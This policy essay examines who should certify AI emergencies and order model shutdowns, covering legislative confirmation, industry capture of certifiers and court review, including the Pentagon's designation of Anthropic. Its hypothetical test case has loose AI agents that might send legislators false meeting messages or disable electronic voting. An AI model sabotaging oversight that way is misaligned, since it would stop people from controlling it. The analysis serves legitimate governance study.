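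The bill's largest gap is its exemption for emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* reported in 2019 that a similar exemption covered all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force. Senators wanted to leave presidents free to impose sanctions. The exemption would also have covered the tariff emergencies of 2025. In announcing his bill, Cohen complained that President Carter's emergency over Iran is still in effect, but that emergency rests on IEEPA, so the bill would probably not affect it.

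The exemption would apply if a president used IEEPA after a foreign government stole an AI model's weights. The bill also would not cover any shutdown that needed no declaration under the National Emergencies Act, such as the June order to Anthropic or an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress wanted a vote on AI emergencies, it would therefore have to require one in the AI statute. That would also be true under the rival National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025, which would also require approval by Congress and would end every emergency after five years. Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on that bill since it went to committees in June 2025.

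Even if a legislature voted, it might block few declarations made on a pretext. The Congressional Budget Office expected in 2019 that Congress would approve most declarations, although presidents might make fewer of them. A president whose party controls both houses would usually win the vote, and could then cite it as proof that the emergency was real.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on December 3, 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the state and sympathizing with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked the gates, so some members climbed the fence. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building while staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

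By about 1 am, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law, including 18 from the president's party. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 am, six hours after declaring it.

South Korea has the kind of disapproval rule that failed in Washington, but its president has no veto. Its constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly also has only one chamber, and many of its members were in or near Seoul that night. Most members of Congress go home for the weekend, some of them across the country.

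The members in Seoul also needed little evidence, because everyone could see that the country was not at war. They could not have seen for themselves at 1 am whether several hundred software agents were still active. The vote is strong evidence that a legislature can reject an obvious pretext within hours, but weak evidence that it can judge a doubtful emergency as quickly.

### Ottawa, February 2022

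Canada's Parliament faced a more doubtful case in 2022. Truck drivers and other protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, had occupied central Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. On February 14, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The declaration let the government ban certain gatherings and direct banks to freeze accounts.

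A declaration under the Act takes effect at once, but the government must put a motion to confirm it before both houses within seven sitting days, even if they are in recess. The emergency ends if either house votes no. The Act sets no deadline for the vote, so the emergency continues while members debate.

The government introduced its motion on February 17. Police began clearing the Ottawa protest the next day, during the debate, and the House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185–151. Liberals and New Democrats voted for it, Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against. When the Senate took up the motion on February 22, several senators demanded to know why the emergency should continue now that the streets were clear. Trudeau revoked it the following day, before the Senate could vote. The only vote came a week after the declaration, when police had done most of what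 the government wanted the powers for.

The Act also required a public inquiry and a report to Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end. Justice Paul Rouleau reported in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but said he reached this conclusion "with reluctance" and that reasonable people could disagree with it. In January 2024, a Federal Court judge ruled that no national emergency had existed. Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that finding in January 2026. The appeal judges said the protests, though disturbing, "fell well short of a threat to national security".

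Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the government's appeal. The government argues that the lower courts used hindsight instead of asking whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had at the time. A government would make the same argument after any AI shutdown, because officials on the first evening will know much less than a court does two years later.

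The Commons confirmed a finding that two courts later rejected. Members voted mostly along party lines and on far less evidence than the inquiry gathered, so the vote was a poor test of whether the finding was accurate. The vote's benefit was that the government knew beforehand it would have to defend its decision in public within days. Ministers also knew that an inquiry would follow, whichever way Parliament voted.

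### Limits on governors

American states have tried confirmation more than the federal government has, mostly because of COVID-19. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that he could veto the resolution, much as a president can after *Chadha*. Voters amended the state constitution in 2021, so an emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's signature. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and the legislatures of Kentucky and Ohio also limited their governors' emergency powers.

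In October 2026, an article from the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, argued that states should set such limits for AI before anyone needs them. It called the pandemic reforms "reactive and unnecessarily partisan" because they came after governors had already used the powers. Under its proposal, a governor could act immediately, but the declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the governor could not use the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property.

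The article also proposes an objective trigger, perhaps a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's internal warning would not be enough by itself. The developer's call in the test case is such a warning, so a governor would need independent confirmation before acting. That could take two hours if an AI safety institute had a duty officer, or days if nobody was on call. It would be safer to let the governor issue the order first and require the independent finding within a day.

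The proposal concerns governors, whose orders would work badly against a model that runs in several states. But a ratification deadline could apply just as easily to a president or a cabinet secretary.

### What is different about AI

Legislators would find an AI declaration as hard to check as journalists would, and the government might refuse to show them the evidence. Canada had a milder form of this problem. Senators took an oath of secrecy before their debate, and two ministers later declined to answer some of a parliamentary committee's questions, citing cabinet confidentiality. In 1981, a Canadian commission had recommended that the government publish its reasons for an emergency and show the sensitive parts to a committee in private. Congress could adopt this approach for AI through its intelligence committees, which already have secure rooms and cleared staff.

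Secrecy is easier to fix than members' lack of expertise. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. Few members or their staff could tell from a log whether agents were still active, so most would probably follow their party, as Canadian members did. An independent finding would help here too. If CAISI had to publish its estimate before the vote, members could debate whether, say, a 60 percent chance of a real emergency justified cutting off hospitals, which is the sort of question voters elect them to answer.

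The ARTICLE ONE Act handles recesses badly. If Congress is away, the leaders of both parties in both houses would have to agree that the public interest warranted recalling it. One leader could therefore prevent the vote and let the emergency lapse. Canada's rule is better because the recall does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The agents might also have entered the legislature's own systems. Members could receive false messages about where and when to meet, or find that the electronic voting system was not working. This should not stop a vote, since the House called the roll aloud until 1973, but it could delay one by a day or two. The ARTICLE ONE Act could allow a longer delay. If an attack or another emergency made it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the Act's 30 days would begin only when Congress next convened. A president could therefore put off a vote by keeping members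 out of the Capitol, as Yoon's soldiers tried to do at the Assembly. A fixed final date, perhaps 60 days after the declaration, would remove the incentive to do this.

Congress might also miss the deadline. It let government funding lapse for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, although members knew when the funding would expire and what a lapse would cost. Funding bills invite bargaining because members can add almost anything to them. A yes-or-no vote on one AI shutdown order gives them less to trade, which makes an accidental lapse less likely, but a party could still withhold its votes to get something else.

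### From Friday evening to a vote

Suppose Congress has added a confirmation rule to the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer calls at 6 pm on Friday, and the homeland security secretary orders a shutdown at 9 pm and sends the written finding to Congress. If the finding is a false alarm and nothing else ends the order, the cost depends on the deadline. These figures use the earlier invented rate of $2 million an hour, plus 12 hours to restore service:

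| Deadline for the vote | Rule with that deadline | Cost of a mistaken shutdown that lasts until then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | $360 million |
| 14 days | Cato Institute proposal | $696 million |
| 21 days | Pennsylvania's constitution | $1.03 billion |
| 30 days | ARTICLE ONE Act | $1.46 billion |

A legislature is therefore too slow to be the first check on a mistaken shutdown. Something faster, such as the 24-hour expiry suggested earlier, has to catch most false alarms. A very short deadline for Congress would also be risky. With a three-day deadline, the shutdown would lapse if too few members got back to Washington by Monday night, and agents still active would do $240 million of harm a day.

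Seven days seems about right for an order this drastic, and Canada's House of Commons voted within that time. The resolution would have to go straight to the floor, because a seven-day deadline leaves no room for committees to hold it for ten. On Saturday the secretary would brief the leaders of both parties in private. Members would fly back on Monday and read CAISI's published estimate, and the intelligence committees would question the developer on Tuesday. The House could vote on Wednesday and the Senate on Thursday, a day before the deadline.

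If the agents are contained by Sunday, the secretary would lift the order and Congress would have nothing left to confirm. Congress should still receive a report and hold a hearing, because otherwise a secretary could avoid scrutiny by keeping every shutdown under a week. Canada's Act similarly requires an inquiry even after a short emergency.

Congressional confirmation wouldn't help if the secretary refused to certify, because Congress would have no finding to vote on and might not hear about the call. The law could require the developer to notify congressional leaders directly, as it could with the expert panel. The leaders could then publicize the danger or try to get a law passed ordering the shutdown. If the president vetoed it, an override would need 290 representatives and 67 senators.

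## How could AI companies sway the certifier?

Fixed terms and confirmation votes protect a certifier from the president, but the certifier would still depend on AI companies for evidence. A company could mislead even an honest certifier without lying.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally get the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has only a little. If a shutdown would cost a developer $10 million a day, its lawyers will be on the phone by 6:30 on Friday evening, but the bank customers whose accounts the agents might reach won't be calling. The industry gives votes and money to politicians who help it. Stigler also thought that firms seek rules that keep out new competitors, so a company that asks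 for regulation may be serving its own interests.

The trouble with this theory is that almost any behavior seems to fit it. A company that opposes a shutdown power is protecting its revenue, and one that supports it is burdening its rivals. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture has to:

- describe what the public interest required, in enough detail that others can dispute it
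- show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it

Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models before release shows how hard it is to prove capture. A draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the signed order gave it 30. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a consultant says Trump delayed signing after industry pushback, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks. If so, industry pressure moved the policy in the industry's favor. It is less clear that the public lost. Under a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent test often needs at least 20 business days, or four weeks, which 30 days just covers. Someone alleging capture would have to explain why the government needed the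 other 60 days.

### Who holds the evidence

Evaluators often get much less than four weeks. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power", since no law requires them to give outsiders access.

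Even a careful evaluator has reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no payment from them, but it discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products encourage "a cordial relationship". An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the company's next model. This affects the certifier, because those reports will be much of what the government knows about a model when it has to decide whether there is an emergency.

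During an incident, the government depends on the company even more, because few outsiders can interpret its logs. On June 27, OpenAI's staff misread an early sign of the Hugging Face breach. If an official had phoned that day, the staff would probably have said, sincerely, that nothing was wrong.

### People and money

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers a revolving door between government and AI companies nearly unavoidable, because hardly anyone else knows how to evaluate the companies' models. Companies can also influence regulators who aren't hoping for a job. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes *cultural capture*, in which regulators come to share the views of people they respect and often meet. METR discloses that it shares a research center with AI company staff, and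 that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. These ties don't show that its findings are biased, and two of its staff helped write the most critical detailed account of OpenAI's breach.

Political money can influence elected officials most directly. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These sums matter most if the certifier is a president, a legislature, or an official the president can dismiss.

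### Three phone calls

Companies want different things from a certifier. The developer in the test case probably wants no finding, or a narrow one that leaves its model running. A rival might phone the government the same evening to urge a shutdown, knowing that the hospitals and banks would need a new supplier by Monday.

The other company has the most advanced models, and it suggests a national emergency that would stop every company from releasing new ones. If it is four months ahead, and being ahead is worth $1 billion a month, a six-month freeze would keep it ahead for ten months instead of four, which would be worth about $6 billion more. All three callers may believe what they say, and any of them may be right.

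### Amazon's call

Something like the rival's call preceded the June order against Anthropic, although Amazon's leadership, rather than the researchers who found the flaw, went to the government. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* relies on one unnamed source, who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who warned senior officials. *Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter AI Central, adds that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic's later work on the technique leaves little doubt that the research was real.

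Amazon's motive is harder to establish. It sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and the order did not affect Amazon's models. But Amazon had also invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to buying $100 billion of computing from Amazon and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon stood to lose a good deal from a crisis at Anthropic. An accusation of capture would fail Carpenter and Moss's third condition, because there is no evidence that Amazon intended to harm a competitor, and the public would want it to report a dangerous flaw.

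An official can use a rival company's warning without trusting that company. The obvious check is to try the reported technique on other companies' models, including those of the company that gave the warning. Anthropic ran this check itself, but only after its own models were offline.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does not specify who chooses the auditor, so in practice each company will choose its own.

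The companies have a reasonable case for this arrangement. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares it to auditing in finance, and notes that AI developers know things that regulators don't and that detailed technical rules could soon be outdated. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties or supervising agency. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her description of the text is accurate.

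The more serious gap for a certifier is that the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to send the findings to the government. An auditor might have warned the board in the spring that the developer could not contain its agents, and the official who answered the phone on Friday would not know.

The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 give some idea of what to expect. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found better testing for flaws a year later, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. One reviewer, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, couldn't tell whether the companies would have made the improvements anyway.

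Anthropic has gone further than the accord in one respect, by paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. These evaluators could see far more than SecureBio did. However, Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies, and according to NPR, the two firms did not address this conflict of interest in their press releases. Anthropic says it eventually wants government or pooled money to pay for the work.

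### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI made a much more detailed proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, on June 2, 2026. CAISI would test the most capable models before their public release, companies would hire outside auditors every year and report critical incidents, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

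OpenAI's stated reasons are that elected governments should set the rules and that evaluation should draw on several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan grants that keeping a government censor away from releases is a legitimate aim, but points out that the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can finish two tests in the time allowed and five companies submit models at once, three may release theirs without a completed test. She also objects that the companies would hire and pay their own auditors, which seems unnecessary when there are only about five leading developers and the government could assess them itself.

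Khan's most important criticism concerns how CAISI would measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would develop the measures with the companies, using figures they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure defines what counts as dangerous. A certifier would inherit that definition, so if the companies had helped set the danger line a little too high, the certifier could miss emergencies for years even if nobody lobbied it when they arose. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say.

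Eight days later Anthropic published a stricter framework, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

### Calls to slow down

Laboratory leaders have also asked the whole industry to slow down. The main example is Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. A call to slow down is not a request for an emergency declaration, but a president could cite it in support of one. The usual argument for slowing down together is that a company that slows alone loses ground to those that don't. Competition law makes agreements to slow down risky, and OpenAI's framework includes a request for legal certainty so that developers can cooperate on safety.

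Skeptics think the leading AI companies may be protecting their position. Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Amodei's call let the largest laboratories present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and that they can absorb the costs of those rules more easily than smaller competitors can. Khan similarly calls mandatory audits and tests a "tollbooth" for startups that reach the most advanced level, and warns that companies could use talks about safety to agree on when to release models.

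Secrecy makes the skeptics' view harder to dismiss. In August, the White House briefed large developers on its unpublished plan for reviewing new models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing, which suggests that they did not write the plan.

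A certifier can judge a company's request partly by asking whether the measure would bind that company. The leading company would lose little from a freeze on new models while it sells the best existing one. Anthropic's framework would let the government block the leader's next release, which could cost it a great deal, so the framework is better evidence of sincerity than a general call to slow down, even though smaller firms would find the tests harder to afford.

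### Closing the routes

Compulsory incident reports stop a company from staying silent if the law defines an incident clearly. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later nobody had settled which incidents count. Reporting also works badly for open-weight models because people can download them and run them where the developer can't see.

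Protected whistleblowers can tell the certifier what the company's report left out. Existing laws on financial fraud provide usable wording. But if the statute protects only warnings about a "severe risk" without defining the term, an engineer won't know whether phoning the government could get her fired. It would be better to protect anyone who reports a danger in good faith, and to give employees the duty officer's number.

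With access to raw logs, the certifier's own staff can check the company's interpretation of them. Copies should go to storage outside the company as events happen, because AI agents or frightened employees might alter the originals. The certifier can also learn from a company's failure to send logs. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an emergency is real, and that companies hand over their logs within an hour in 90 percent of false alarms but only half of real emergencies. If an hour passes with no logs, the chance that the emergency is real rises to 68 percent. A company that knew the certifier reasoned this way would have a strong incentive to send its logs.

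Using several sources of evidence helps only if they don't share the same errors. In an earlier example, phoning the affected companies raised the estimate from 30 to 79 percent. A second source of equal quality, such as a cloud provider's own traffic records, would raise it to 97 percent. An expert who had only listened to the same calls would not raise it further.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, but it helps the certifier decide how much weight to give a company's advice. During a possible emergency, the certifier could ask each company that calls which of its products compete with the developer's model. Conflicts that arise from who pays the auditors need a different remedy, such as a levy on all developers to fund auditors whom the government selects and rotates.

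Cooling-off periods, which bar officials from taking industry jobs for a year or two after they leave, reduce the temptation to please a future employer. They also deter recruits, since the government already pays less than the companies do. Excluding everyone with industry experience would shrink the pool of qualified candidates much more. Only a few dozen organizations worldwide evaluate AI, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI testing for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had dealings with the companies.

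In the earlier example, three on-call experts who were each right 70 percent of the time had a majority that was right about 78 percent of the time. If excluding people with industry experience meant using experts who were right only 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 65 percent of the time. One member who always sided with the developer would do more damage. The panel would then recognize a real emergency only when both other members did, which would happen 49 percent of the time. A member who always voted to certify an emergency at a rival company would be just as harmful in a false alarm. Congress could keep industry expertise and avoid these biased votes by letting people who had recently left an AI company, or who still owned its shares, explain the logs to the panel but not vote.

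## Will courts review the finding?

A developer that thinks a shutdown order is mistaken, or suspects that a rival's phone call prompted it, can ask a court to set the order aside. American judges usually avoid deciding whether an emergency exists, but they do decide whether an official responded to it lawfully. A lawsuit over an AI emergency could raise four separate questions:

- *Existence*: do the facts amount to an emergency? In the test case, are the agents really loose and dangerous?
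- *Power*: does the statute allow this measure? A law about production may not allow a shutdown.
- *Procedure*: did the official take the steps the statute requires, such as consulting another department?
- *Reason*: is the stated reason the real one, or a pretext?

### Whether an emergency exists

In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that a 1795 law let the president alone decide whether an emergency justified calling out the militia, and that his decision bound everyone else. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had sued after a marshal seized his goods to pay a court-martial fine for refusing to report for duty in the War of 1812. The Court worried that soldiers would otherwise demand proof before obeying, and that the proof might be a state secret. Both worries would apply to an AI shutdown.

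Such deference can go badly wrong. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified forcing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld reports that contradicted the army's claim.

Courts have occasionally rejected a government's claim of emergency. In 1931 the governor of Texas declared that oil producers were in a state of insurrection and used troops to limit their output. The Supreme Court found in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) that nothing had justified this. Courts have been far more reluctant to rule against presidents. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a challenge to the border emergency itself as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

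In the National Guard cases of 2025, lower courts departed slightly from *Martin v. Mott*. After Trump sent troops to Los Angeles, a federal appeals court rejected his claim that no court could review the decision, but it asked only whether the decision fell within a "range of honest judgment", a phrase from *Sterling*. In Oregon, Judge Karin Immergut found his description of Portland "simply untethered to the facts". Appeals judges split over whether she had deferred to him enough. Lower courts may therefore reject a finding that is plainly false, but an AI finding would rarely be plainly false within hours of being made.

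### Power and procedure

Judges can often answer the question of power by reading a statute, without seeing any secret evidence. That makes it the easiest way to rule against a president:

- In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court did not dispute President Truman's claim that a steel strike would endanger troops in Korea. It ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills.
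- In the border wall suits, a federal judge in California ruled that the wall was not military construction needed to support troops, as the statute required. An appeals court agreed in 2020. Most of the spending continued during the appeals, and Biden ended the emergency before the Supreme Court ruled.
- In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency.
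- In *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), a provisional ruling, the Supreme Court kept the Guard off the streets of Chicago. The law let Trump call up the Guard if he could not enforce federal law with "the regular forces". The Court thought this probably meant the regular military, and that the government had not shown the military could lawfully do that work in Illinois.

Procedure mattered most when Trump used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. The Act applies in a war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion" by a foreign government. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that each detainee must have notice and a chance to go to court, and in May it ruled that about 24 hours' notice was too little. It did not decide whether an invasion was happening. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in September that there was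 none, but the full court set that ruling aside four weeks later to rehear the case.

Courts would probably treat an AI case the same way. If a president closed a data center under section 706 of the Communications Act, a judge could decide whether a data center is a "navigational aid" without deciding whether the AI agents were dangerous.

### The real reason, and who gave it

Two Supreme Court cases about hidden motives came out differently. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers argued that the president's limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries carried out a campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The Court upheld the order 5–4 because immigration law required only that the president find these travelers' entry harmful to the national interest, and the order could reasonably be understood to rest on security concerns.

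A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court reviewed the commerce secretary's plan to ask about citizenship on the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a department to request it. The Court held that the law allowed him to add the question, but sent his decision back because the reason he gave was contrived.

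Judges defer to the government more on immigration than on the census, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes largely from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the APA, and in 1994 that a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Someone challenging a president therefore has to show that the president breached the Constitution or clearly lacked any legal power to act. A cabinet secretary, whose decisions the APA covers, also has to show a judge the evidence and give a reasoned explanation.

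If Congress gave the homeland security secretary the power to certify an emergency, the APA would apply even if the president had told the secretary what to find, unless the new statute said otherwise. An expert panel or AI safety institute with that power would also count as an agency. If it only advised, it would mainly supply evidence for the record. A vote by Congress to confirm the finding would make a challenge harder, because the president would be acting with Congress's approval.

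Congress can also exempt an agency from most APA review, as it did in the 2018 export control law. The June order to Anthropic relied on that law, so a court would have judged Commerce Secretary Lutnick almost as leniently as a president.

Courts have the least power when an official refuses to certify. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and a judge can normally order an official to act only when a statute requires a specific step. If a statute gave the secretary 30 minutes to answer an institute's finding in writing, a judge could order the secretary to answer but usually could not dictate the answer.

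### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The closest case about AI began with a contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

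On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal findings followed on March 3, under two statutes.

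Hegseth did not certify an emergency, but his findings had much in common with certification. A cabinet secretary found a danger to national security, and the findings took effect immediately. Because courts review the two statutes by different routes, as Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explains, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9. It claimed that the government was retaliating against its public statements. The two courts gave nearly opposite answers:

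| Question | Federal court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the danger exist? | No evidence suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its models | The Pentagon's fear was reasonable |
| Did the statute cover it? | No, because the law concerns hostile acts by an "adversary" | Yes, because the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Did officials follow the procedure? | No, and the errors mattered | Any shortfalls were harmless |
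| Was the stated reason the real one? | No, it was retaliation for speech | Yes, it was a contract dispute |

In the California ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, signed the memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Regulations assigned the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, not to Michael, who was the official negotiating with Anthropic.

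Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped making that claim. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that Michael would have written this to a company he considered a saboteur.

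The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic was manipulating Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

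Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and should mean something similarly hostile. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) suggests that the majority's reading could extend even to a software company that cuts off customers for not paying.

The different wording of the two statutes explains why the courts could disagree about Hegseth's power, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. Their disagreement about his reason is harder to explain. The majority fairly noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term. That explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic, which the government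 conceded he had no power to give. The courts may have disagreed partly because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation.

The California court has permanently blocked the designation it reviewed, but the other remains in force, so contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

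A broad definition made it much easier for the government to win. The AI Kill Switch Act also defines loss of control broadly, and challenges to the secretary's orders would go to the same appeals court. A judge there could agree that an incident was trivial and still have to accept that it met the definition. The main argument against the order would then be that it broke the Act's proportionality rule.

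### The record a judge would want

The two rulings give a fair idea of what a certifier should be able to show:

- documents written before the order that describe the facts and how the certifier knew them
- a technical assessment by someone who was not negotiating with the company
- the milder measures the certifier considered, such as suspending some accounts, and why they would not work
- the company's answer, or the reason there was no time to get one

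After the June order, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department explain what threat it saw, how Anthropic could fix it, and whether other companies' models were likely to share the flaw. A judge would want to know the same things, and the comparison with other models would help expose a pretext.

No certifier could assemble all this between 6 pm and 9 pm on a Friday, and a court should not expect it. But courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so a court could strike down an order because the one page written on Friday night gave too little support, even if later evidence would have justified the order. If orders expired after 24 hours, each renewal would be a new decision with its own record. The secretary could defend Saturday's renewal with the evidence gathered by then, and the developer would have had a day to reply.

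When a case involves secret evidence, judges can read the classified part in private and require the government to show the other side the rest. In 2012, President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing his finding that the company was a security threat. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit still held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

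The same rule would work fairly well for AI, partly because the company already has most of the evidence. The government's secrets would probably be intelligence reports or CAISI's test methods. Lin found that a chance to respond would have corrected the Pentagon's main technical mistake. The rule has an exception for real urgency, so in the test case the developer might not get to respond until after the shutdown, but that chance should still come quickly. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive Hegseth's formal determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

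Technical evidence is a bigger problem than secrecy, because few judges can read an agent's logs. A judge may appoint a neutral expert, but the hearing might end before anyone finds one. It would help if courts listed, before any emergency, experts with security clearances and no ties to the developer or its rivals. CAISI's staff could explain the evidence, but they would not be neutral if CAISI had made the finding.

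### How long relief takes

A company may obey an order within hours, as Anthropic did in June, while courts usually take weeks or months. This table counts days from the government's action:

| Case | First ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | 21 days, against the president | 55 days, against him |
| Tariffs, 2025–26 | 116 days, against the president | 384 days, against him |
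| Illinois National Guard, 2025 | 5 days, against the president | 80 days, against him |
| Anthropic, in California | 27 days, against the government | 181 days, mostly against it |
| Anthropic, in Washington | 36 days, refusing to suspend the designation | 206 days, for the government |

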